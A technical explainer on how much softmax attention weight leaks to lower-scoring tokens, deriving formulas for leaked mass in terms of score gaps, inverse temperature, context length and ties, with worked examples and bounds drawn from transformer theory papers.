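# How much softmax attention leaks to lower-scoring tokens: the effect of score gaps and sequence length

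## How an attention head picks out the highest-scoring token

Transformers, the neural networks behind most of today's large language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols. They represent each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Attention heads move information from one position in the sequence to another. For a given position, a head scores every token within its reach, turns the scores into weights using a function called softmax, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Some heads put most of their weight on the highest-scoring token, but softmax always gives some weight to the other tokens. Their total weight depends on how far their scores fall below the highest score and on how many of them there are.

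### Queries, keys, values and scores

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the standard method. A head uses three learned matrices to turn token vectors into queries, keys and values. The query comes from the position whose output the head is computing. Every token the head can attend to supplies a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which contributes to the output in proportion to the token's weight. To compare a query with a key, the head takes their dot product by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key. The result is the token's attention score, which many papers call a logit.

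Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

Here s_j is the score of token j, and n is the context length, the number of tokens the head attends over. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that "softargmax" would be the more precise name, since the function returns weights marking where the maximum lies rather than the maximum itself.

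### A five-token example

The same paper calls a function sharp if its output depends on only a fixed number of its inputs, however many there are. Finding the largest number in a list is sharp because the output depends on only one input. A softmax head always computes a weighted average, which is not sharp, so it can only approximate the maximum.

In the simplest version every vector has length one. Each token is a whole number, its key is that number, its value is that number too, and the query is always 1. The score of a token is then just the number itself. For the list 2, 5, 3, 7, 6 the head computes the following (own arithmetic):

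| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 5 | 148.41 | 0.089 | 0.443 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 7 | 1,096.63 | 0.654 | 4.580 |
| 6 | 6 | 403.43 | 0.241 | 1.444 |
| Total | | 1,675.95 | 1.000 | 6.512 |

The token 7 is the winner, the key with the highest score. The other four tokens are competitors, and together they take 0.346 of the weight. This total is the leaked mass, λ. It lowers the head's output from the correct answer, 7, to 6.51. Rounding to the nearest whole number still gives 7, but only narrowly. Adding a second 6 to the list lowers the output to 6.41, which rounds to 6.

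The same weights do less harm with a different choice of values. Suppose the value vector has a separate slot for each possible number, with a 1 in the slot for the token's own number and 0 elsewhere. The output is then the list of weights, and a later step can take the largest entry. That entry is 0.654, for the number 7, compared with 0.241 for 6, so the answer is right even though the leak is as big as before.

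Training produces similar heads. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers. They found that the score rose by an average of 1.236 for each increase of 1 in the number, close to the slope of 1 in the table.

### Hard attention

Hard attention is an idealised alternative to softmax that gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token. In the list above, the 7 gets a weight of 1, so the head outputs exactly 7.

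Hard attention comes in two forms that differ only when several tokens share the top score. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among them, so with scores of 2, 7, 3, 7 and 6, each 7 gets a weight of one half. Unique-hard attention picks one of them, usually the leftmost or the rightmost. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) notes that some older papers use "hard attention" to mean the average-hard form and others use it to mean the unique-hard form. Average-hard attention is also called "saturated attention". In computer vision, "hard attention" means something different from both forms.

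Theorists like hard attention because the exponentials in softmax are awkward to analyse, as *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) says. They have used it to design transformers on paper that match parentheses or evaluate formulas of temporal logic. But Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, observe that for many of these tasks nobody knew a construction that uses softmax. Some researchers have argued that average-hard attention realistically describes trained transformers. We can test this for a particular head by measuring the leaked mass, which is the share of attention that goes to lower-scoring tokens.

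### Why no competitor gets exactly zero

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token with a finite score gets a positive weight. Even a score of −1,000 adds exp(−1,000), roughly 10 to the power −434, to the total. Since the weights sum to one, the highest-scoring token's weight is below one whenever another token has a finite score. A weight is exactly zero only when masking sets the token's score to minus infinity. Most language models mask tokens that come later in the text than the query, so those tokens add nothing to the total.

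All this holds in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round very small ones to zero, which is called underflow. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) warns that softmax is prone to underflow, especially in low-precision formats. If the winner's exponential is 1, a competitor's exponential rounds to zero once the competitor's score is about 104 lower in the standard 32-bit format, or about 17 lower in the 16-bit half-precision format (own arithmetic). The recipes in the *Cookbook* use this rounding. Yang and colleagues note that scaling up the queries until every competitor's exponential rounds to zero makes softmax exactly equal to average-hard attention.

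Real heads do not seem to operate at such extremes, at least in 32-bit arithmetic. Veličković and his co-authors fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, and the largest gap they found between the highest and lowest scores in any head was 32.74. The exponential of −32.74 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is well within the range of a 32-bit floating-point number.

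### Only gaps matter

Adding the same constant c to every score leaves the weights unchanged. It multiplies each exponential and their total by exp(c), which cancels in the division. In the example, subtracting 7 from every score gives −5, −2, −4, 0 and −1, whose exponentials are 0.007, 0.135, 0.018, 1 and 0.368. Dividing these by their total, 1.528, gives the same weights as in the table.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the same number from every score does not change the weights. Transformer code usually subtracts the highest score before exponentiating, because large positive scores would produce exponentials too big to store. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) calls this the safe form and reports that all the major deep-learning frameworks use it.

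Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. If the highest-scoring token leads another token by Δ, it gets exp(Δ) times as much weight. A token scoring 7 therefore gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of one scoring 6, and e² ≈ 7.39 times the weight of one scoring 5. Adding tokens leaves these ratios unchanged but reduces each existing token's share of the total, so more attention leaks to lower-scoring tokens as the list grows, even if the gaps stay fixed.

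### Inverse temperature

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the attention weights, but multiplying every score by a constant does. The inverse temperature, β, multiplies every score before softmax, and therefore every gap between scores. Papers often express this as division by a temperature, τ or θ, equal to 1/β.

With β = 0, all five tokens in the example get a weight of one fifth, and the head outputs the plain average, 4.6. The table shows β = 1. At β = 2, the weight on the 7 rises to 0.867 and the output to 6.85, and at β = 5 they reach 0.993 and 6.99 (own arithmetic). As β grows without bound, the weights for any fixed list of scores approach those of average-hard attention. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses this limit to derive hard attention from soft attention.

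An ordinary trained head has no separate parameter for β. Doubling all its query vectors has the same effect as doubling β, so the head's sharpness depends on the size of its learned matrices. Veličković and colleagues prove that a wide spread of scores requires either large matrices or large input vectors. Dividing the dot products by √d makes the head less sharp. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced this division on the suspicion that vectors with many components give large dot products, which push softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the network, are extremely small. Because of these small gradients, a head with almost no leak is hard to train further.

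Veličković and his co-authors advise against training with softmax and then switching to hard attention. In lists longer than those in training, the wrong token sometimes has the highest score. Softmax still gives the right token some weight in these cases, but hard attention gives it none, so switching lowers accuracy.

### Why the size of the leak matters for reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's learned weights, what algorithm it runs. For attention heads, the usual starting point is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper splits a head into a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the attention weight goes, and an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines how a token affects the output once it has weight. The two can be studied separately because the rest of the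 head is a linear function once the attention weights are recorded and held fixed. Much of what the paper found in the OV circuits was copying. In one small model, 10 of 12 heads appeared to raise the probability of whatever token they attended to.

Combining the two halves gives a short description of a max-finding head: it attends to the largest number and copies it. Taken literally, this describes hard attention. The actual head does something slightly different on every input, and the difference can be computed from the scores and values. On the five-token list, the head outputs 6.51 instead of 7.

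How small the leak must be depends on the next stage of the network. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) gives an example in which every entry of every value vector is 1, 0 or −1. A weight above 2/3 on the intended token is then enough for the next layer to recover exactly what hard attention would have delivered. If the intended entry is 0, the other tokens contribute less than 1/3 in total, so the output stays between −1/3 and 1/3. If it is 1, the intended token contributes more than 2/3 and the others subtract less than 1/3, so the output stays above 1/3. Likewise, if it is −1, the output stays below −1/3. The head in the table puts a weight of 0.654 on its highest-scoring token, just short of 2/3, but at β = 2 the weight would be comfortably above it.

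In their proofs, Gross and colleagues assume that whatever their description of a head leaves unexplained takes the worst possible values. Under that assumption, errors that are small in practice can add up until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. Such a proof therefore needs an upper limit on the weight that goes to lower-scoring tokens, and knowing that most of the weight goes to the highest-scoring token is not enough.

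### The kinds of evidence

The softmax formula gives the exact leaked weight for any set of score gaps, but not the gaps that occur in real heads. Theorems about growing contexts apply to every head that meets their conditions. For example, Veličković et al. prove that if all scores stay within a fixed range, each token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows, which they call dispersion. Such a result can still matter little at the lengths people use, because the width of the range determines the length at which the decline becomes a problem. Models with random scores describe the typical case instead of the worst one, and their accuracy depends on the distribution they assume.

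Proofs about trained heads use the learned weights to guarantee a level of accuracy over all possible inputs. Gross and colleagues proved such guarantees for transformers with one layer and one head. Controlled experiments can test sequences too long for every input to be checked. Veličković and colleagues trained a single head to find the maximum in sets of up to 16 items, then kept doubling the size of the set. The weights were sharp at the trained sizes and drifted towards uniform beyond them. This shows the failure in a network built for the purpose, but not how often it affects large language models. Measurements inside language models address that question directly. On the 4,000-token code file, the distance between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B. This distance limits how sharp the heads can be, but their actual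 sharpness also depends on all the scores in between.

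## Leaked mass for one winner and a given set of gaps

Take a head with a single winner, and write Δ_j for the gap between the winner's score and the score of competitor j. The winner gets exp(Δ_j) times as much weight as that competitor. If the winner's weight counts as one unit, then, competitor j's weight counts as exp(−Δ_j) units, and the competitors together have

S = exp(−Δ_1) + exp(−Δ_2) + … + exp(−Δ_(n−1))

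units. The whole total is 1 + S, so the leaked mass is exactly

λ = S / (1 + S)

and the winner keeps 1/(1 + S). In the five-token list from earlier, the gaps below the 7 are 1, 2, 4 and 5. They give S = 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.018 + 0.007 = 0.528 and λ = 0.528/1.528 = 0.346, the same leak as before.

S is the odds of the leak, the total weight on competitors divided by the weight on the winner. It is easier to work with than λ because each competitor adds its own term independently. A second 6 in the list adds another 0.368, which raises S to 0.896 and the leak to 0.473. When the leak is small, S and λ are nearly equal; for example, S = 0.01 gives λ = 0.0099. An inverse temperature β changes each term to exp(−βΔ_j), so the gaps below include β unless it appears separately.

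### Competitors at one gap

In the simplest case, all n−1 competitors score exactly Δ below the winner. This happens in some hand-built transformers, such as one in the *Cookbook*, where Yang and colleagues describe a head that fetches the value stored at a given position. Each position's key has a 1 in its own slot and 0 everywhere else, and the query has its only 1 in the slot of the position to fetch. The matching key scores 1 and every other key scores 0, so Δ = 1.

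With equal gaps S = (n−1)exp(−Δ), and taking natural logarithms gives

log(λ/(1−λ)) = log(n−1) − Δ

The left side is the log-odds of the leak. It rises with the log of the number of competitors and falls by one for each unit of gap. Multiplying the number of competitors by ten adds log 10, or about 2.30, so the gap must grow by 2.30 to keep the leak the same. If the number of competitors doubles, the gap must grow by 0.69. When Δ equals log(n−1), exactly half the attention leaks.

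By this formula the lookup head is useless as it stands. With 1,000 competitors at a gap of 1, it leaks 99.7% of its attention (own arithmetic). To find the gap it needs, solve for Δ. A leak of at most ε requires

Δ ≥ log(n−1) + log((1−ε)/ε)

The first term depends only on the number of competitors and the second only on the tolerance. The table gives the required gap for several combinations of the two (own arithmetic).

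| Competitors, n−1 | 50% leak | 10% leak | 1% leak | 0.1% leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.50 | 6.90 | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 9.10 | 11.50 | 13.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 16.01 | 18.41 | 20.72 |

Reducing the lookup head's leak to 1% requires multiplying its queries by 11.5 for 1,000 competitors and by 18.4 for a million.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the same rule for one relevant token among N−1 irrelevant ones: to hold a fixed share of the attention, the relevant token needs a score advantage of order log N. The paper calls this "a steep requirement", but it is rather mild for someone choosing the weights by hand, since a 100,000-fold increase in competitors multiplies the gap for a 1% leak by only 2.7. It is harder for a trained head to meet, because its matrices stay the same however long the text becomes, and it gets a larger gap only if the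 text has tokens that produce one.

### Evenly spaced scores

The log(n−1) term comes from putting all the competitors at the same gap. Suppose instead that the scores go down in equal steps, with the first competitor s below the winner, the next 2s below, and so on. Writing r for exp(−s), the competitors' terms are r, r², r³ and so on, a geometric series. Summing it gives

λ = (r − rⁿ) / (1 − rⁿ)

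which is always less than r. The leak therefore never exceeds exp(−s), however many competitors there are. A step of 1 caps it at 36.8%, and a step of 4.61 caps it at 1%.

The simple max-finding head from earlier, which scores each whole number by its own value, meets this condition on any list without repeats. On the list 1, 2, 3, …, 1,001, the head leaks just under 36.8%. If every number below 1,001 is replaced with 1,000, the leak rises to 99.7%, even though the best competitor is still one below the winner (own arithmetic).

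Yang and colleagues use a two-sided version in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, where the winner can be anywhere in the sequence and the scores fall by at least γ with each position away from it on either side. They call this shape a ziggurat. There can now be two competitors at each distance from the winner, so S is at most 2r/(1−r), where r is now exp(−γ), and the leak is at most 2r/(1+r). That is 53.8% for γ = 1 and 1.3% for γ = 5 (own arithmetic). The paper states its result for the head's output, which differs from that of hard attention by at most 4·exp(−γ) times the size of the largest value. The proof bounds the total absolute difference between the softmax weights and the hard-attention weights, which is exactly twice the leak because the winner's weight is λ below 1 and the competitors' weights add up to λ.

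For table lookup, the same paper uses scores that fall quadratically on each side of the winner, with gaps of γ, 4γ, 9γ and so on. Distant positions therefore add almost nothing to the leak. With γ = 1, the leak is at most 43.6%, and nearly all of it goes to the winner's two neighbours (own arithmetic).

These caps do not depend on n, but the range of scores they require grows with n. A thousand competitors in steps of 4.61 span 4,610 units of score. In their constructions that attend to the previous or next position, Yang and colleagues get such ranges by either scaling the position vectors in proportion to n or lowering the temperature in proportion to 1/n. If the range stays fixed, the steps must shrink as the number of competitors grows. A thousand competitors spread evenly over 10 units have a step of 0.01. The cap is then exp(−0.01), or about 99%, and the actual leak is almost exactly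 that.

### A few close competitors and many distant ones

Real score lists seldom look like either pattern. A more useful picture has a small group of competitors near the winner and a large group far below. If a competitors have gap A and b competitors have the larger gap B, then

S = a·exp(−A) + b·exp(−B)

The close group takes more of the leak as long as the distance between the groups, B − A, is greater than the logarithm of their size ratio, log(b/a).

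For an example, put 10 competitors at a gap of 3 and vary the number at a gap of 12 (own arithmetic).

| Competitors at gap 12 | Leaked mass | Share of the leak going to the 10 close ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.5% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 35.9% | 89.0% |
| 100,000 | 52.7% | 44.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 86.9% | 7.5% |

The first 10,000 distant tokens add little to the leaked mass. The groups receive equal total weight when there are about 81,000 distant tokens (10 × exp(9)). Beyond that, the distant tokens receive most of the leaked mass, even though each one's weight is negligible.

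*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measures how far the scores of distracting passages fall below the score of the passage with the answer. It does this in the language models' attention heads that do most of the retrieving, roughly 1–2% of all heads. It uses scores rather than weights because many weights underflowed at 128,000 tokens. The gap was 5.83 smaller for "hard" distractors than for "easy" ones. Since exp(5.83) is about 340, one hard token adds about as much to S as 340 easy ones. If a tenth of the distracting tokens are hard, they account for about 97% of what the distractors add to S.

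By the same figures, hard tokens would contribute more to S in total than easy ones once they made up about 0.3% of the distractors. Deleting every easy token from the 10% mixture would reduce S by less than 3% (own arithmetic). But the estimate assigns one gap to all hard tokens and another to all easy ones. Within each group, the exponential gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a few unusually high-scoring "easy" tokens could change how much each group contributes.

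A close group that grows with the context leaks more than either fixed group. Suppose 1% of the competitors lie within 3 units of the winner. With 100,000 competitors, they alone bring S to about 50 or more, so the leak is at least 98% (own arithmetic). *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calls this "score dilution" and proves that the winner's weight vanishes as the context grows if a constant fraction of the tokens stays within a fixed distance of it. The paper concludes that retrieval in the worst case needs a margin that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the context length. This requirement doesn't apply to every set of scores, since evenly spaced scores with a fixed step never need a larger margin as the context grows.

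### Bounds from the smallest gap

Often the only gap anyone knows is the smallest one, between the winner and its best competitor. Call it Δ_min. Its term alone contributes exp(−Δ_min) to S, and no other term is larger, so

exp(−Δ_min) ≤ S ≤ (n−1)·exp(−Δ_min)

The leak equals 1 − 1/(1+S), which rises whenever S rises. Putting both ends into the formula gives

1 / (1 + exp(Δ_min)) ≤ λ ≤ (n−1) / (n−1 + exp(Δ_min))

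The leak equals the upper limit when all competitors have the same gap, and approaches the lower limit when all but one have much larger gaps. The two limits are log(n−1) apart in log-odds, so the bound gets looser as the context grows. With 1,000 competitors and a smallest gap of 5, the bound allows a leak anywhere from 0.7% to 87%, and simple arrangements of the gaps cover most of that range (own arithmetic).

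| Gaps of the 1,000 competitors | Leaked mass |
|---|---|
| All at 5 | 87.1% |
| One at 5, the other 999 at 8 | 25.5% |
| One at 5, the other 999 at 12 | 1.3% |
| Evenly spaced: 5, 10, 15, … | 0.7% |

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) proves the lower half of the bound by keeping one competitor in the softmax denominator and dropping the rest, which can only raise the winner's weight. This gives an upper limit on that weight that depends only on the score gap between the winner and the remaining competitor. To keep the leak to 1%, every competitor must therefore score at least 4.60 below the winner, even if there is only one. With 1,000 competitors, a smallest gap of 4.60 is necessary and a smallest gap of 11.50 is sufficient. Between those values, whether the leak stays within 1% depends on the other 999 scores.

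The upper half is more common in published proofs, usually turned round to give a sufficient β. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, need an attention head that picks, from a grid of numbers, the one nearest to a target. Their lemma for a unique largest entry takes scores x₁ > x₂ ≥ … and guarantees that no softmax weight differs from its hard-attention value by more than ε, provided that

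β ≥ (log(n−1) − log ε) / (x₁ − x₂)

No single competitor can receive more than the total leaked mass λ, so the winner's weight always has the largest difference, and the lemma's error is λ itself. The proof starts from the exact value S/(1+S), drops the denominator to leave S, and then replaces every gap with the smallest, which gives the bound (n−1)exp(−β(x₁−x₂)).

The second step barely loosens the bound when the leak is small. For 1,000 competitors at a gap of 1, the lemma requires β = 11.513 for a 1% leak, while the exact formula requires 11.503. Nearly all the slack comes from the third step. If the 1,000 competitors were evenly spaced one unit apart, β = 4.61 would be enough, well under half the lemma's value (own arithmetic).

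Other constructions choose their scale in much the same way:

- *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) is the origin of a widely used limit of 2n·exp(−γ) on the total difference from hard attention, where γ is the smallest gap. The paper also builds heads that select particular positions out of T. To reach accuracy ε, one of these constructions uses a query matrix of size at most log(2T/ε), so the weights grow only logarithmically with the context.
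- In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues use that limit to repair their lookup head. They scale the queries until the gap is log(8N), where N is the longest input allowed. The total difference from hard attention is then at most 1/4, small enough for a later layer to round the result to 0 or 1 when the stored values are 0s and 1s.
- *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) requires β ≥ log(4NM)/Δ_N, where Δ_N is the gap for inputs of up to N tokens and M is a constant that reflects how strongly the rest of the network can magnify a leak. This keeps the leak below 1/(4M), and one setting of the weights works for every permitted length up to N.

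The limit of 2n·exp(−γ) is uninformative when the gap is below log n, because it then exceeds 2, the largest possible total difference from hard attention. For 1,001 tokens and a gap of 5, the limit is 13.5, while the exact formula, which keeps the denominator, caps the leak at 87%. The limit is only slightly loose at the gaps people design for. With N = 1,000, the *Cookbook*'s gap of log(8N) is 8.99. The leak is then at most 11.1%, so the total difference is at most 22.2%, compared with the guaranteed 25% (own arithmetic).

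### How sharply the leak responds to the gap

When all the competitors share one gap, increasing it by a small amount reduces S at a rate equal to S. The leak in turn changes with S at a rate of 1/(1+S)². Multiplying the two gives the derivative

dλ/dΔ = −S/(1+S)² = −λ(1−λ)

The leak changes fastest with the gap at λ = 1/2, where the derivative is −1/4 and an extra 0.1 of gap removes about 2.5 percentage points. The absolute change is small when λ is near 0 or 1, but near 0 each extra unit of gap still divides the leak by nearly e, or 2.72.

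The leak falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the gap Δ grows, with its centre at Δ = log(n−1). The leak drops from 90% to 10% over 4.39 units and from 99% to 1% over 9.19 units. Adding competitors shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape, so these widths are the same for ten competitors as for a million. With 1,000 competitors, the leak is 90% at a gap of 4.71, 50% at 6.91 and 10% at 9.10 (own arithmetic).

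The leak changes much more gradually with the number of competitors than with the gap. At a gap of 10, the leak is 10% with about 2,400 competitors, 50% with about 22,000 and 90% with about 198,000. At any fixed gap, going from 10% to 90% takes 81 times as many competitors, so a head can put most of its weight on the winner at one length and most of it elsewhere at a length about 100 times greater.

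The logistic curve also holds for unequal gaps if only the winner's score changes. Raising that score by one unit widens every gap by one, which divides S by e and lowers the log-odds by exactly one. Lowering a single competitor's score has a smaller effect. If that competitor has weight w, the leak falls at a rate of w(1−λ) per unit. Lowering the score of a competitor with a tiny weight therefore barely reduces the leak, even if it is one of many that together take most of the leaked mass.

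A change in β rescales the gaps, so its effect depends on how wide they are. A head with 1,000 competitors leaks 1% when they all score 11.50 below the winner. Reducing all its scores by 10% narrows that gap by 1.15 and raises the leak to 3.1%. With a million competitors, the head needs a gap of 18.41 for a 1% leak, and the same reduction raises the leak to 6.0% (own arithmetic).

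## Ties, near-ties and repeated maxima

The formulas so far assume that only one token has the highest score, but several can tie, for example when a word recurs in a text or when the largest number in a list appears more than once. Two different tokens can also have scores so close that softmax gives them nearly equal weight.

### Two keys

When a head attends to only two keys, the higher-scoring one gets a weight of

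1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

and the other gets the rest. This is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of 3 splits the attention about 95/5, a gap of 1 splits it 73/27, and a gap of 0.1 splits it 52/48 (own arithmetic).

Hard attention gives all the weight to the higher-scoring of two keys, however small the gap, so softmax differs from it most when the scores are nearly but not exactly tied. With a gap of 0.001, hard attention splits the weight 100/0, while softmax splits it almost exactly 50/50.

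The leaked mass also jumps when two keys tie. It falls from almost 50% at a gap of 0.001 to zero at a gap of zero, because the lower-scoring key stops counting as a competitor and becomes a joint winner, although the attention weights barely change. A leak near 50% can therefore be harmless or can badly distort the output, depending on whether the two keys carry similar values.

### Copies of the winner and copies of competitors

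Suppose r keys share the top score and m competitors all score Δ below them. If each winner's weight counts as one unit, the winners have r units and the competitors have m·exp(−Δ), so

λ = m·exp(−Δ) / (r + m·exp(−Δ))

and each winner gets (1−λ)/r. Taking log-odds gives

log(λ/(1−λ)) = log m − log r − Δ

When r tokens tie for the highest score, the leak shrinks exactly as much as it would if a single highest-scoring token's gap grew by log r. Similarly, c tokens tied at a lower score together receive as much weight as one token whose gap is smaller by log c.

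In the five-token list from earlier, 2, 5, 3, 7, 6, the 7 exceeds the 6 by 1. Three 6s would outweigh the single 7, because log 3 is 1.10, which is larger than that gap. Adding a second 7 instead halves S to 0.264, which lowers the leak from 34.6% to 20.9% and raises the head's output from 6.51 to 6.71. Doubling every token in the list leaves S, the leak and the output unchanged, because the extra copies of the 7 and of its competitors cancel (own arithmetic).

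The next table has 1,000 competitors at a gap of 8 and varies the number of winners (own arithmetic).

| Tied winners, r | Leaked mass | Weight on all winners | Weight on each winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 85.6% | 42.8% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 1.0% |

### Outputting a value or picking out a position

Whether repeats help depends on what the head has to output. If it has to output the largest number, every copy of that number carries the same value, so only the total weight on the copies matters. Repeats then make the output more accurate.

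Repeated maxima are a problem when the head has to pick out one position. Suppose a list pairs names with scores, and the head should fetch the name next to the highest score. If two people tie for it, the head outputs the average of their name vectors, which may represent neither person.

Raising β cannot break a tie for the highest score. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that when r keys tie for the highest score, no key gets more than 1/r of the weight at any β. This is because the tied keys have equal weights, which cannot add up to more than one. As β grows, the weights of lower-scoring keys approach zero and each tied key's weight approaches 1/r, as in average-hard attention.

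The induction-head task, which Yang and colleagues discuss in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, can produce ties. The network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. If the current token has occurred five times before, all five occurrences match equally well, and different tokens may have followed them. A head that compares only the tokens themselves would blend the tokens that followed all five.

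Other constructions rely on ties. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues set the query and key matrices to zero, so every key scores zero. All keys then tie for the maximum, so the leak is exactly zero and softmax computes a plain average at any length. They use such a head to mark the first position in a text. The values alternate between 1 and −1, and each position averages over itself and all earlier positions. The average is 1 at the first position. At any later position i, it is 0 if i is even and 1/i if i is odd, which is never more than 1/3, so a later layer can tell the first position from the rest.

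### Long lists drawn from a finite range

A long list with few possible values must repeat them. Draw n tokens uniformly from K possible values, and let the score rise by s from each value to the next. In a long list, every value appears about n/K times, so the log r and log c terms cancel. The share of attention on all copies of the top value approaches

(1 − exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−Ks))

which is very close to 1 − exp(−s) unless Ks is small. With ten values and a step of 1, the share is 63.2%, and it stays there as the list grows (own arithmetic).

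| List length, n | Copies of the top value | Weight on all copies | Weight on each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 63.2% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | about 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.063% |
| 1,000,000 | about 100,000 | 63.2% | 0.00063% |

Each copy's weight falls in proportion to 1/n, as the dispersion result of Veličković and colleagues implies, but the total weight on the top value does not vanish, because that value is repeated. If a list of 10,000 tokens has the same range of scores but only one token at the top value, with the rest spread evenly over the nine lower values, the top value's share drops to 0.15% (own arithmetic).

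The step size limits how large the share can be. A step of 0.1 across a hundred values gives a share of only 9.5%. A step of 1.236, the average slope that Gross and colleagues found in their max-finding transformers, would give 71%, although those models take only four numbers as input.

Uneven frequencies change the leak by the same log rule. If the value just below the top is 20 times as common as the top value, its copies together act like a single token with a gap smaller by log 20, or 3.00. With a step of 1, the effective gap is −2.00, and the leak is at least 88%. Short lists also deviate from the formula. With 100 possible values and a list of 100 tokens, about 37% of lists lack the top value. The highest value present then takes its place, usually with only one or two copies, so the leak varies a lot from list to list (own arithmetic).

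All this assumes that copies of a token have equal scores. Transformers usually add information about position to the queries and keys that a head compares, so two copies tie exactly only if the head's scores don't depend on position. If position affects the scores slightly, the copies nearly tie. Their total weight hardly changes, but it is no longer split equally among them.

### A close runner-up among many competitors

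Bounds based on the smallest gap say little about near-ties, since they require an enormous β when the top two scores are close. Hu and colleagues handle this case in a separate part of their lemma. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three highest scores, and let δ = x₁ − x₂, which may be zero. If

β ≥ (log(n−2) − log ε) / (x₁ − x₃)

then every softmax weight is within ε of what it would be if the top two keys were the only ones. The winner gets about 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)), the runner-up gets about the remainder, and the other keys get almost nothing. The required β depends on the gap to the third-highest score and not on δ.

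The proof compares the top-scoring key's actual weight with its weight in the two-key case. The actual weight is smaller by the two-key weight multiplied by the total weight on the other n−2 keys. That total is at most (n−2)·exp(−β(x₁−x₃)), which is below ε under the condition on β.

Suppose one key scores 0.01 below the top key and 1,000 others score 1 below it. A β of 11.5 is enough to keep the combined weight of those 1,000 keys under 1%, but it splits the weight on the top two keys 53/47. Giving the top key 99% of the pair's weight requires a β of about 460 (own arithmetic).

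Hayase and Karakida construct a family of score lists in which the runner-up's gap from the top score, (log 2)/log n, shrinks as the context length n grows, while every other key's gap, log n, widens. With β equal to the square root of log n, the top two weights each approach one half and the rest approach zero. At a million keys, the winner gets 55% of the weight, 45% leaks to the runner-up, and the other 999,998 keys get a negligible share (own arithmetic).

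Splitting attention between near-tied tokens does little harm in the head that Hu and colleagues build. Their head picks the grid point nearest to a target number, so a near-tie arises when the target lies almost midway between two neighbouring points. The values of these points differ by one grid step, so the output cannot move by more than that step however the weight divides between them.

In one example, an attention head scores each point on the grid 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 by minus half its squared distance from a target of 0.449. The point 0.4 scores highest, 0.0001 above 0.5 and 0.0099 above 0.3. At β = 675, the lemma bounds the error in each weight at 1%. The points 0.4 and 0.5 get about 52% and 48% of the weight, and the head outputs 0.448, which is closer to the target than either point (own arithmetic).

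Near-ties are more of a problem when neighbouring grid points write to different slots of the output vector. A 52/48 split then puts about half the answer in each of two slots. For that version of the construction, Hu and colleagues' theorem excludes an arbitrarily small region of inputs around the near-ties.

Sharper attention can also spoil ties that a construction needs. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues consider a head whose scores are each off by up to ε because of approximations in earlier layers. They show that the total difference from average-hard attention is at most

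2n·exp(−βΔ) + 4βε

where Δ is the smallest gap below the winners. Raising β shrinks the part due to competitors but enlarges the part due to errors in the scores. If two keys should tie but their scores come out 0.002 apart, β = 11.5 still splits their weight 51/49, while β = 1,000 splits it 88/12 (own arithmetic).

### Breaking ties by position

A head that must attend to a single position can break ties by adding a small position-dependent term to each score. The *Cookbook* lists a bias of 1/(j+1) for position j, which favours the leftmost of the tied keys, and a bias of −1/(j+1), which favours the rightmost. Under average-hard attention, any difference in score, however small, puts all the weight on the highest-scoring key. Softmax attention puts nearly all the weight there only if the difference is large.

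Yang and colleagues work out how large in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*. They assume that every key below the top score is at least 1 below it, while any number of keys may tie at the top. A head with a smaller gap must first scale up its scores. For any γ > 0, the following replacements for the score s_j make softmax imitate unique-hard attention:

| Key to select among those tied | New score for position j |
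|---|---|
| Rightmost | 2γn·(s_j + j/(2n)) |
| Leftmost | 2γn·(s_j − j/(2n)) |
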